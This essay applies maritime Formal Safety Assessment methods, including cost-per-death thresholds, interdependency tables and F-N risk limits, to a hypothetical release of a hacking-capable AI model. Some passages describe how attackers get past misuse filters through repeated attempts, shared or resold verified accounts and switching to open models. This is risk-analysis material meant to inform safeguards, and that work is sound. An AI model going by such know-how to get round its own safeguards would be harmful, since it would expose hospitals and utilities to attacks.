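A misuse filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests may stop far fewer than 99% of attackers, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the attempts are not independent, and the developer can close an account after the first few. The analysts therefore need to estimate what share of attackers the filter stops.

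Verified-user access has a similar weakness, because the person who passes the check may not be the person who uses the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing the attackers' low costs largely to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the developer may have verified the reseller's identity correctly and still not know who is using the model. Ordinary accounts probably supply much of this trade today. Stricter checks would make the trade harder, but a verified account would also sell for more.

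### Side effects and measures that influence each other

Measures can create new hazards, and the IMO wants the group to look for them. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire in a ship's hold but can suffocate anyone still inside. Sprinkler water that cannot drain from a vehicle deck can make a ferry unstable. Checking the identity of an AI model's users leaves the developer with a store of personal documents that hackers would like to steal. A misuse filter may block a hospital's own engineers during a cyberattack because their questions resemble the attacker's.

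A safeguard can also make other safeguards less effective. Rathi and Radford point to two studies from 2025 in which models trained on a smaller amount of harmful text were harder to teach to refuse correctly. A developer that adopts both safeguards can't assume each will work as well as it did alone.

For such cases, Rev.2 has an *interdependency table*. The group lists the options down the side and again across the top, then notes whether adopting the first would have a strong, weak or no influence on the second. If the influence is strong, the analysts must reassess the second option before anyone adopts the two together. A simple version for the illustrative release could include backups for hospitals as a third option:

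| If this option is in place... | Verified-user access | Misuse filters | Hospital backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified-user access | – | Strong | None |
| Misuse filters | Strong | – | None |
| Hospital backups | Weak | Weak | – |

The first two measures strongly influence each other because they deal with the same users. Neither changes how well a hospital can restore its data after an attack. The backups weakly influence the other two, since some criminals will give up on ransomware once hospitals stop paying, which leaves fewer attacks to prevent.

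The table is meant only as a warning about combinations that nobody has calculated. The first FIRESAFE study shows how analysts can miss useful options without such a check. It acknowledges that its options also affected other parts of the risk, and that some options dropped before the detailed analysis might have been worth their cost if the analysts had counted these effects. EMSA later published a combined assessment of options that the two studies had considered separately.

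### Two options for the illustrative release

Suppose the developer in the illustrative case has two options. Option 1 gives only verified users access to the model's hacking skills, bans resale, and checks for shared accounts. Option 2 uses misuse filters, with staff to review what they block. All the effects below are hypothetical.

Option 1 cuts scenario A by 60% and scenario D by 50%. Since A causes 1 expected death per model-year and D causes 10, it averts 0.6 + 5 = 5.6 of the 11 deaths. Option 2 cuts both scenarios by 40%, which averts 0.4 + 4 = 4.4.

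It would be wrong to add these up and conclude that the two options together avert 10 deaths. The filters can only stop attacks that the access checks have let through. For D, this is easy to see in the event tree from step 2. Option 1 halves the number of serious attempts, from 20 to 10 per model-year, and option 2 lowers the share in which the model's help is decisive from 0.05 to 0.03:

10 × 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0003 per model-year

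D still causes 3 expected deaths, at 10,000 deaths each time, and A causes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Together, the two options therefore reduce expected deaths from 11 to 3.24, averting 7.76. If option 1 is already in place, adding the filters averts only 2.16 expected deaths, about half of what they would avert alone.

Even 7.76 assumes that the filters work as well on verified users as on everyone else. The people who get past an identity check are likely to be more skilled or better organised than those who fail it, and so better at getting past a filter too. If the filters stop only 20% of their attacks instead of 40%, the total falls to 6.68. The possible range is wide:

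| How the two options overlap | Deaths averted per model-year | Added by the filters |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop only attacks that the access checks also stop | 5.6 | 0 |
| The filters stop 20% of the attacks that pass the access checks | 6.68 | 1.08 |
| The filters stop 40% of the attacks that pass the access checks | 7.76 | 2.16 |
| No attack would fail at both | 10 | 4.4 |

The last row is the sum, which is correct only if the two options stop entirely different attacks. The true figure could still be somewhat above 7.76, because identity checks can make filters more effective. If the developer bans someone after a few blocked requests, that person can't just open a new account under another name. To find out which effect is larger, the developer could have testers with verified accounts attack the filters and compare their success with that of anonymous testers.

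### When attackers switch to another model

An attacker who can't use this model may use another, and the NCSC's report suggests that many could. The agency saw attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, with tools that offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. If a criminal can use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, to hold a hospital's data to ransom, the developer's restrictions may do more to protect its own reputation than to protect the hospital.

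In principle, the illustrative study already excludes such attacks, because it counts only those that would not have happened without the model. But the analysts estimate the number of these partly from trials that compare attackers with and without the model. If the comparison group has no AI at all, the analysts attribute to this model help that a free one could have given. Suppose that 70% of the attacks in scenario A and 20% of those in scenario D could go ahead with another model. The expected deaths attributable to this model then fall from 11 to 0.3 + 8 = 8.3, and verified-user access averts 4.18 deaths instead of 5.6. The developer should therefore give the comparison group the best model that attackers can easily get. The developer in the illustrative study did this, so the original figures do not need correcting.

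Substitution is probably easier in A than in D. Two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The NCSC called this new result "a significant step up in cyber capability" a week after its warning about cheap models, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If only the strongest models can do this, restricting them still helps against the worst attacks.

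The difference shrinks with time. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that US companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely longer than that. A restriction may therefore lose much of its effect while the model is still in service.

Measures that strengthen the defenders don't have this problem. A hospital with good backups is safer whichever model the attacker uses, and the NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The developer could also let hospitals and utilities use the new model to find their own weaknesses before releasing it to anyone else. In the event tree, such a measure lowers the probability that the target's defences fail.

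### What a delay can achieve

The benefit of delaying a release is hard to assess because it depends mostly on what people do with the time. In the illustrative case, suppose the developer postpones the release by three months. If the model then stays in service for a full year, the delay only postpones the 11 expected deaths. If its successor replaces it on the original date, the model is available for nine months instead of twelve, and the delay averts a quarter of the expected deaths, or 2.75. If utilities also use the three months to repair their systems, and the probability that their defences fail drops from 0.01 to 0.006, D causes 6 expected deaths per model-year instead of 10.

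In a real case, Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what its developer intends. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

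The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

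The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Six weeks is roughly the time Anthropic gives up on one training run. The 2 to 3 days are how much later dangerous AI would arrive, which is one kind of benefit. Neither figure includes the benefit Anthropic gave as its main reason, which is that the new model will be better protected from the day it exists. That could matter a lot because nobody can take back stolen weights, so improving security in the model's second month would not help if thieves had copied it in the first.

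The value of the delay also depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay achieved little, though the security work may still have been useful. Another commenter replies that a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the company's earlier plans.

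Other forms of delay look more effective in the same forecasts. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this rule stayed in force throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, but it makes sense that a pause between each model and the next would cause more delay than a single late start, because it slows a process in which each model helps to build its successor.

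Amodei also argues that a company acting alone can start a "Race to the Top". If it shows that a precaution is possible, recruits and customers start to ask for it at other companies, and competitors follow. A short delay could then have effects well beyond the company's own models. The forecast of 2 to 3 days leaves out these effects, which would be hard to verify because competitors may have other reasons for slowing down.

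Lifland welcomes these steps but wants far more. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei does think the US lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

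Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If a few months are enough, a company can wait on its own. If the work needs many years, a company that waits alone will probably fall behind before it has finished, and others will release models of similar ability in the meantime. A rule could apply to all developers, as an IMO rule applies to every ship of a type, however careful its owner. That would remove most of the problem, but it would do nothing about the open models that attackers have already downloaded.

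## Step 4: comparing costs and benefits

Shipowners could always spend more on safety, so regulators need a way to tell which measures are worth their cost. In step 4, analysts work out what each risk control option costs per death averted. They then compare the result with a threshold, the most the IMO considers reasonable to spend on averting one death.

### The two ratios

Analysts use two versions of this figure, the *gross cost of averting a fatality* (GCAF) and the *net cost of averting a fatality* (NCAF). IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) sets out the formulas:

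GCAF = ΔC ÷ ΔR

NCAF = (ΔC − ΔB) ÷ ΔR = GCAF − ΔB ÷ ΔR

ΔC is the option's cost, ΔR is the number of deaths it averts, and ΔB is its economic benefit, all measured against the base case over the same period. Suppose a better sprinkler system costs $2 million over a ferry's lifetime and averts 0.5 expected deaths. Its GCAF is $2 million ÷ 0.5 = $4 million. If it also prevents $500,000 of fire damage, its NCAF is $1.5 million ÷ 0.5 = $3 million.

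The economic benefits can go to people other than the shipowner. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to mention savings on repairs and lost cargo, as well as on pollution cleanup and losses to tourism and fishing.

### How much to spend on averting a death

The threshold applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, when nobody knows who would otherwise die, and it is not the price of a particular person's life.

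One way to set a value on preventing a death is to find out what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which economists call their *willingness to pay*. Researchers can ask them, or observe how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $87 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $8.7 million and could expect one fewer death. Richer people can pay more, so the result depends partly on whom the researchers study.

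Analysts can also infer a threshold from past decisions. If regulators have usually adopted measures that cost up to $3 million per death averted and rejected more expensive ones, their implicit threshold is $3 million. Using it keeps new decisions consistent with past ones, but it also repeats the errors in those decisions.

A third method is the *Life Quality Index*, which combines income and life expectancy in one measure of welfare:

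L = g^w × e^(1 − w)

Here g is a country's annual output per person, e is life expectancy, and w is the share of their lives that people spend working, which indicates how they trade income against free time. A safety measure lowers g, because someone has to pay for it, and raises e. It is worthwhile as long as L does not fall. If averting a death saves half a lifetime on average, the most that society should pay for it is:

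g × e × (1 − w) ÷ (4 × w)

With illustrative values of $45,000, 80 years and one-tenth of life spent working, the limit is $8.1 million. If the share of life spent working is one-eighth, the limit drops to $6.3 million. A modest change in one input can therefore shift the result by more than a fifth, even though the index looks more objective than a survey.

Norway proposed the $3 million figure in 2000, and it was still in Rev.2 in 2018, although analysts were supposed to update it every year, either by about 5% or with the Life Quality Index. At 5% a year, $3 million in 2000 would have grown to $7.6 million by 2019. In 2024, Norway asked the IMO to revise the figure. Germany and IACS agreed and proposed $8.7 million, which the researchers Hamann and Cichowicz had calculated from 2019 data. Most of the proposed increase therefore makes up for two decades without an update.

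The safety committee had received the $8.7 million proposal when it approved the new threshold in Rev.3, so the calculations below use both the proposed figure and the old one.

Both figures assume that accidents cause injuries as well as deaths. For a hazard that can only kill, or only injure, the threshold is halved. Dividing the half for injuries and ill health by 35 gives the value of one year of healthy life, which is about $43,000 with the old threshold and $124,000 with the proposed one.

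*Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Spouge, 2015), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, compares the criteria for ships with those of several other industries and modes of transport. An AI developer would have to adopt one of these figures or derive its own. It should do so before it calculates any ratios, because a developer that already knows the ratios can choose a threshold that gives the answer it wants.

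### Costs and benefits on real ships

Estimating ΔC can take more work than one would expect from the formula. In a study of bulk carriers that Japan submitted to the IMO in 2002, the analysts added up the cost of extra steel, paint and labour, because the market prices of new ships rise and fall with demand. For a new Panamax ship, a size built to fit the Panama Canal, a second layer of side plating came to about $424,000. The second layer also takes up cargo space, so the analysts added about $542,000 for lost income, which more than doubled the option's cost and therefore its GCAF.

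Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions. For the smallest ships, a different assumption about lost cargo space would have raised the total from $297,000 to $493,000. The analysts ignored some other costs, such as the income an existing ship loses while in the shipyard for the work.

To estimate ΔR, experts reviewed past accidents and judged whether each option would have helped. A rating of "may be effective" counted as half. For example, if an option would probably have helped in 8 of 20 past losses and possibly in 6 others, its effect would be (8 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 55%.

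For new ships, Japan reported a GCAF of $0.2 million for thicker steel to allow for corrosion, and $0.7 million for recent rules on structural strength and on staying afloat with a flooded hold. Both are far enough below the old threshold that a fourfold error would not change the conclusion. A third figure, $0.1 million for extending the rules to ships under 150 metres, is less reliable because the study left out the cost of the extra watertight compartments these ships would need.

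Another early case concerned helicopter landing areas on passenger ships. IACS lists papers on the subject that Italy and the International Council of Cruise Lines, an industry association, submitted to the IMO in the late 1990s. A landing area has to bear a helicopter's weight, while a pick-up area only needs enough clear deck for a helicopter to hover above and winch up a patient. In March 2000, the association's 17 cruise lines agreed to provide a pick-up area on every ship. MarineLink's *Cruise Council Unanimously Adopts New Safety Policies* (2000) notes that international law recommended this but did not require it.

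A cheaper alternative like this can change the assessment of the expensive one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a landing area costs $2 million and averts 0.1 deaths over a ship's life, while a pick-up area costs $100,000 and averts 0.09. The landing area costs $20 million per death averted compared with doing nothing. But it costs $1.9 million more than the pick-up area and averts only 0.01 more deaths, which is $190 million per additional death averted.

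### The two options for the illustrative release

The same issue arises in the illustrative AI release. Option 1, verified-user access, averts 5.6 deaths per model-year and costs $40 million a year. Option 2, misuse filters, averts 4.4 deaths per model-year and costs $15 million a year. All of these figures are hypothetical.

| | Cost per model-year | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
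| Option 1 alone | $40 million | 5.6 | $7.1 million |
| Option 2 alone | $15 million | 4.4 | $3.4 million |
| Both options | $55 million | 7.76 | $7.1 million |
| Adding option 2 to option 1 | $15 million | 2.16 | $6.9 million |
| Adding option 1 to option 2 | $40 million | 3.36 | $11.9 million |

Every row in the table fails the old threshold of $3 million, though option 2 alone comes close. All but the last row pass the proposed threshold of $8.7 million.

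The last row is nevertheless a good reason to reject the pair. Once the filters are in place, identity checks cost $11.9 million for each further death averted. The pair's average is only $7.1 million because the filters cost so little. A developer that started with option 1 would not notice the problem, since option 1 passes and so does adding option 2 to it. Analysts should therefore start with the option that costs least per death averted, then judge each addition by its cost per further death averted. Japan handled the overlap in much the same way, applying a second option's effect only to the risk that the first had left.

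We can check the result by valuing each averted death at $8.7 million and subtracting the costs. The annual net benefit is about $23 million for option 2 alone, about $13 million for both options together and about $9 million for option 1 alone, so option 2, the filters, is the best choice.

When the options overlap more, the pair can still pass even though whichever option is added second fails. If the filters stop only 20% of the attacks that get past the identity checks, the pair averts 6.68 deaths at $8.2 million each. Adding the filters second costs $13.9 million per death averted, and adding the identity checks second costs $17.5 million.

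### How much depends on the rarest scenario

Nearly all of these averted deaths come from scenario D, the attack on essential services, and the analysts know its frequency only very roughly. If D is 27 times rarer than they estimated, option 1 averts 0.79 deaths a year at $51 million each, which is too expensive to justify. If D is 27 times more common, option 1 averts 135.6 deaths a year at $0.3 million each, which is well worth the money.

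The analysts can make the uncertainty more manageable by calculating how common D would have to be for each option to pay off. At $8.7 million per death, the answers are:

| How often D happens | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than once in about 3,000 model-years | Neither option |
| Between once in 3,000 and once in 700 | Filters only |
| More than once in about 700 model-years | Both options |

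The central estimate of once in 1,000 model-years falls in the middle row. But the average frequency from step 2, 0.0093 per model-year or about once in 108 model-years, makes both options worthwhile. The result depends heavily on how the same uncertainty is summarised, so a report that gives only one GCAF for each option would leave out what decision makers most need to know.

### Lost sales

The developer might also say that identity checks drive customers away. If the checks reduce sales by $200 million a year and the developer counts all of that as a cost, option 1 costs $240 million ÷ 5.6 = $43 million per death averted, six times as much as before.

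This overstates the cost. A developer that sells less also spends less on running the model, so it loses only the profit on those sales. Not all of that profit would be lost to society, because if a customer buys a similar service from a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the developer loses. The remaining losses are those of customers who get nothing as good elsewhere, plus the extra trouble for those who stay.

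The distinction matters here because an extra $9 million a year in costs would push option 1 over the proposed threshold. A developer may want to calculate its own profits, but it should account for them separately because the threshold is meant for costs to society.

### How the ratios can mislead

*Formal Safety Assessment: an updated review* (2012) distinguishes between deficiencies that come from applying the method incorrectly and those in the method itself. Both kinds affect step 4.

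The guidelines recommend looking at GCAF first, because analysts can manipulate NCAF by counting more economic benefits for an option they prefer than for the others. Germany and IACS added that including the benefits increases uncertainty, which analysts can avoid if an option already passes on its gross cost. Japan called it a moot point which benefits to count, and counted only the money saved when an option prevents the total loss of a ship.

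Suppose each attack does $10 million of economic damage in scenario A and $20 billion in scenario D. Option 1 then prevents $16 million of damage a year and option 2 prevents $12 million, so their NCAFs are $4.3 million and $0.7 million. Now suppose the developer prefers option 1 and claims that verified access will attract $30 million in business from cautious companies. It makes no such claim for the filters, although they may also attract cautious companies. Option 1's NCAF falls to −$1.1 million, and it now appears better than option 2.

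Negative values like this cause trouble of their own. A negative NCAF means that the option saves more money than it costs, which is good news, but it does not follow that the most negative option is the best:

| | Cost | Savings | Deaths averted | NCAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small measure | $1 million | $2 million | 0.01 | −$100 million |
| Large measure | $10 million | $20 million | 5 | −$2 million |

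The large measure saves ten times as much money and averts 500 times as many deaths, but the small one ranks first. Averting more deaths improves the ratio when costs exceed savings, but makes it look worse when savings exceed costs.

Germany and IACS pointed out a related problem that also affects GCAF. Because GCAF is a ratio, cheap measures with little effect can rank high. A $50,000 warning notice that averts 0.02 deaths per model-year has a GCAF of $2.5 million. It would be the only measure in the illustrative study to pass the old threshold, but it would leave 10.98 of the 11 expected deaths. Germany and IACS therefore wanted analysts to consider how much risk each option removes, and to use other criteria if the ranking is unclear.

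A cost per death does not measure environmental damage, so the IMO added a separate formula for oil spills. In Rev.2, the cost in dollars of a spill of V tonnes is 42,301 × V^0.7233 for all but the smallest spills. A spill of 100 tonnes costs about $1.2 million and one of 10,000 tonnes about $33 million, so the cost per tonne falls as spills get larger. Analysts could derive the formula because they had records of clean-up costs and compensation from past spills.

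### Who pays and who is at risk

GCAF adds up costs and deaths without regard to whose they are. At sea this is often tolerable, because the people in most danger are the crew and passengers, who also get something out of the voyage. The shipowner pays for the safeguards, but also loses money if the ship sinks. The illustrative AI release divides the costs and benefits much less evenly:

| Group | Gain from general release | Deaths expected per model-year | Effect of option 1 |
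|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sales | None | Pays $40 million a year |
| Security professionals | A better tool for finding flaws | No special risk | Must prove their identity, and some fail the check |
| Patients in attacked hospitals | Little directly | 1 | 0.6 fewer deaths |
| People who depend on electricity and water | Little directly | 10 | 5 fewer deaths |

If the developer rejects option 1 as too expensive, it saves $40 million a year, and 5.6 more people are expected to die. Most of them will have had no say in the decision, and some will never have heard of the model. If nobody compensates the losers, they can take little comfort from the common defence that the winners gain enough to pay them and still come out ahead.

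Legal liability could get the compensation paid in scenario A, if courts can trace an attack to the model. It would also give the developer a reason to do the calculation honestly. Liability would probably fail in scenario D, because 10,000 deaths at $8.7 million each come to $87 billion, more than most companies could pay. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that costs more than that.

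The people at risk may also live in countries with very different incomes. A Life Quality Index based on national income would value preventing a death in a poor country at a fraction of preventing one in a rich country. The IMO applies the same threshold to everyone, so a Filipino sailor's death counts as much as a Norwegian passenger's. AI developers should use a single threshold too, since an attack can hit hospitals in any country.

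None of this requires a new formula. The IMO already wants groups to list in step 3 whom each option affects, and the developer could put a table like the one above next to the GCAF. Decision makers could then see when an option's passing or failing mainly harms people outside the company.

### Benefits that a restriction takes away

Rules for ships rarely stop shipping, so an FSA can usually ignore the value of transport itself. But some options for AI involve giving up all or part of the product, and the largest loss may be the good the model would have done.

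Some of that good is also measured in lives. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals repair them. Suppose identity checks keep out some of the people who would have done such repairs, and one more patient a year dies as a result. Option 1 then averts 4.6 deaths instead of 5.6, and its GCAF rises from $7.1 million to $8.7 million, which is at the proposed threshold. Analysts should subtract such deaths from ΔR rather than convert them into money.

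Losing these benefits accounts for most of the cost of withholding the model altogether. If users would lose $500 million a year in value, withholding the model to avert 11 expected deaths a year costs $500 million ÷ 11 = $45 million per death averted. If the frequency of D is at the top of its range, the expected deaths rise to 271 a year and the cost falls to $1.8 million per death averted. The case for withholding the model therefore also depends mostly on the frequency of D.

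Developers may be tempted to count benefits more generously than harms. In the study, an attack is attributed to the model only if it would not have happened otherwise, and benefits should be counted the same way. If criminals could easily switch to another model, most customers probably could too. A developer that calls restrictions useless because everyone has alternatives should also account for those alternatives when estimating its customers' losses.

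### Harm that does not kill

Much of the harm people fear from AI, such as fraud, stolen data, surveillance or voter manipulation, involves no deaths. A safeguard that prevents only such harm has a ΔR of zero and an undefined GCAF, however useful it is.

Analysts can easily account for financial damage by including in ΔB the losses that an option prevents. If the option averts no deaths, they can simply compare its cost with those losses. A formula for data theft modelled on the one for oil spills also seems possible, since insurers and courts have records of what past thefts cost.

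There is no such record for a manipulated election. Analysts could ask people what they would pay to prevent one, but the answers would mean little, because few people have had to make that choice. It is more honest to describe such harms directly, for example by the number of voters reached, and let decision makers weigh them against the cost. The disadvantage is that people tend to overlook items without numbers when the rest of the table has them.

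### Losses on the scale of a civilisation

The thresholds are based on small changes in individual risk and don't make sense for large ones. Someone who would pay $87 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept $8.7 million to die for certain. Valuing the lives of all 8 billion people at $8.7 million each gives a total of about $70,000 trillion, which is several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it or receive it as compensation.

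The loss of a civilisation would also differ in kind from 8 billion separate deaths, because no survivors would be left to rebuild and the people who would have been born later would never exist. Discounting, the usual method for comparing costs at different times, gives very little weight to losses far in the future. At 5% a year, a death a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. That may be reasonable for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it is hard to see why someone's death should matter less because it happens later.

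Some decisions can't be reversed, even if nobody dies. A developer can shut down an online product, but it can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. GCAF doesn't include the value of being able to change a decision later. Analysts can include it by treating delay as a separate option and estimating what the developer would learn in the meantime and how that might change the decision.

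### The case for calculating anyway

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis have a good reply to many of these objections. A developer that rejects option 1 has decided that averting 5.6 deaths is not worth $40 million, even if nobody has calculated the cost per death averted. If the developer writes the calculation down, outsiders can at least see its assumptions and dispute them. Money is also limited. If spending $40 million on backups for hospitals would avert ten deaths, spending it on identity checks instead would avert 4.4 fewer, and someone who refuses to compare the two will not notice the difference.

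Thresholds for the cost of averting a death can also answer part of the objection about very large losses. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. Each person's risk changes only slightly, as the threshold assumes. The safeguard averts 8,000 expected deaths, so at $8.7 million each it would be worth up to about $70 billion, even without counting future generations. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore hardly biased against caution. The method does break down when the change in risk is large. If the safeguard lowered the probability by one in ten, the same calculation would justify charging every person on Earth $870,000, which most people could never pay.

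The evidence is still weak. If the safeguard lowers the probability by one in a billion instead of one in a million, it is worth $70 million instead of $70 billion, and nobody has the data to tell which figure is right. The defenders' argument about openness still holds, since critics can see which guess the result depends on. But critics cannot correct that guess, and a developer can get almost any answer by choosing a different one. For the most serious risks, decision makers may therefore prefer to set a limit on risk that no saving can justify exceeding, and to compare costs only below that limit.

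## Step 5: making recommendations and deciding what risk is tolerable

In step 5, the analysts recommend options to the decision makers and compare the remaining risk with limits on what is tolerable. An option can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk.

### What a recommendation contains

In Rev.2, the IMO asks analysts to compare and rank the hazards and the control options, and to let readers trace each recommendation back to the data and judgements behind it. People without training in risk analysis should be able to follow the report. The analysts should state how uncertain their results are, and make each recommendation specific enough that a committee knows what to adopt and by when.

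Readers cannot trace a result if the report omits the steps that led to it. Germany and IACS therefore proposed that reports give details of the expert judgements in step 2 and the measures the group identified in step 3. They also wanted to make the page limits in the standard report format rough guides.

For the illustrative AI release, "consider stronger safeguards" would be a useless recommendation. A usable one might read:

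- Release the model only with misuse filters and staff to review what they block. This option has the lowest cost per death averted, $3.4 million.
- Within three months, repeat the trials that compare attackers with and without the model.
- If the results put scenario D, the attack on essential services, above once in 700 model-years, add verified-user access within 30 days.
- The frequency of D could be anywhere from 0.00004 to 0.027 per model-year, because three of the estimates behind it are very uncertain.

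All of this follows from step 4. But with the filters in place, the model would still be expected to cause 6.6 deaths per model-year, and the cost-benefit figures don't show whether that is tolerable.

### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

*Individual risk* is the probability that a particular person dies from the activity in a given year. Suppose a cargo ship always has 20 people on board and an expected 0.002 deaths per year. Someone who never left the ship would have a risk of 0.002 ÷ 20 = 0.0001 per year. A sailor who spends half the year on board has half that risk, or 1 in 20,000.

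The IMO's limits on an individual's risk of death are 1 in 1,000 per year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers, and it treats anything below 1 in a million as negligible. Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, trace these figures to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, and expect most ships to meet the limits.

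*Societal risk* is the risk to everyone exposed, including the risk that many people die at once. A ferry can carry a different thousand people every day, each for only a few hours a year. Each passenger's individual risk is tiny, but the ferry can still sink with a thousand people on board.

In the illustrative release, the two measures differ even more. Without further safeguards, the model causes an expected 11 deaths per model-year. Spread over 8 billion people, that is a risk of about 1 in 730 million per year, about 700 times below the negligible level. A developer that looked only at individual risk could conclude that no further safeguards were needed. But the average hides the much higher risk to some people, such as patients on ventilators in hospitals that criminals attack, and the possibility of 10,000 deaths in a single attack.

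### Intolerable, ALARP and negligible

Safety regulators generally divide risks into three regions:

- **Intolerable.** The operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost, or stop the activity.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate. The thresholds for GCAF and NCAF apply here.
- **Negligible.** Nobody needs to reduce the risk further.

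The FSA guidelines place most shipping risks in the ALARP region, with the caveat that nobody has verified this for every type of ship.

For societal risk, the boundaries are two lines on the F-N graph. The IMO's lines have a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. For ferries that carry vehicles and passengers, the upper line is F = 0.1 ÷ N per ship-year, so accidents with ten or more deaths may happen up to 0.01 times per ship-year, and accidents with 100 or more up to 0.001 times. The lower line is 100 times lower. Dry cargo ships have stricter lines, with an upper limit of 0.01 ÷ N.

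The IMO calls its figures illustrative, so analysts have to justify the ones they choose. The lines apply to a ship's total risk, not to the risk from one hazard. An analysis of fires alone can therefore show that a ferry is above the upper line, but it can't show that the ferry is below it, because collisions and groundings add to the total.

Germany and IACS proposed that analysts who study only one category of accident "may simply apply the ALARP principle" and look for cost-effective measures. This assumes that the risk is in the ALARP region, but analysts are supposed to use the F-N graph to establish that. Under this proposal, a developer that assessed cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in three separate studies would never have to compare their combined risk with a limit.

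### The illustrative release against a British limit

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator HSE proposes treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

To apply this to scenario D, we can draw a line with a slope of −1 through that point, which is 50 deaths at 0.0002 per year. The line is F = 50 × 0.0002 ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N, which happens to be the IMO's upper line for dry cargo ships. For 10,000 deaths, the limit is 0.000001 per year, or once in a million years.

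| Safeguards | Frequency of D per model-year | Times above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Misuse filters | 0.0006 | 600 |
| Misuse filters and verified-user access | 0.0003 | 300 |

Both options together cost $7.1 million per death averted, so the package passes the threshold proposed in step 4, but it fails the tolerable-risk test in this step by a factor of 300. Scenario A, the criminal attack with limited harm, also fails, because it happens about once a year and the limit for one or more deaths is once in 100 years.

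This result is much less sensitive to the guess about D than the results of step 4 were. Even at the low end of its range, D's frequency would be nearly 40 times the limit without further safeguards, and 11 times the limit with both options. The developer could therefore conclude that the model fails this test without knowing even roughly how often D would happen. If the central estimate is right, it would take about ten independent safeguards, each halving D's frequency, to bring it below the limit. In practice, the developer would have to withhold the model or wait until utilities are far better protected.

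### Can a limit for one site apply to a worldwide product?

HSE's figure is for a single industrial site, while people all over the world would use the model. Applied to the whole airline industry, the same limit would allow one fatal accident per century. Airline accidents killed 414 people in 2012, a fairly typical year for safety at the time, yet few people would conclude that the world should have given up flying.

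Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, consider it inappropriate to transfer societal risk criteria between industries, because industries differ in how much they benefit society. For example, when the Dutch authorities applied their criteria for industrial plants to the area around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the risk was far above the limit. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the criteria were unsuitable, rather than that the airport was unacceptable. They may be right, but the comparison still showed that people near the airport lived with a risk the authorities would not have allowed a factory to impose. Whether the airport's benefits justify that risk is a political question, which the authorities might not have noticed without the comparison.

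The limits also differ widely from one another, even for similar activities. The table extends the British limit in the same way as above and takes the others from Spouge and colleagues:

| Activity | Upper line | Limit for 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial sites, Netherlands | 0.001 ÷ N² | Once in 10 million years |
| Industrial sites, Flanders | 0.01 ÷ N² | Once in 1 million years |
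| Industrial sites, Hong Kong | 0.001 ÷ N | Once in 100,000 years |
| Industrial sites, Britain | 0.01 ÷ N | Once in 10,000 years |
| Vehicle and passenger ferries, IMO | 0.1 ÷ N | Once in 1,000 years |

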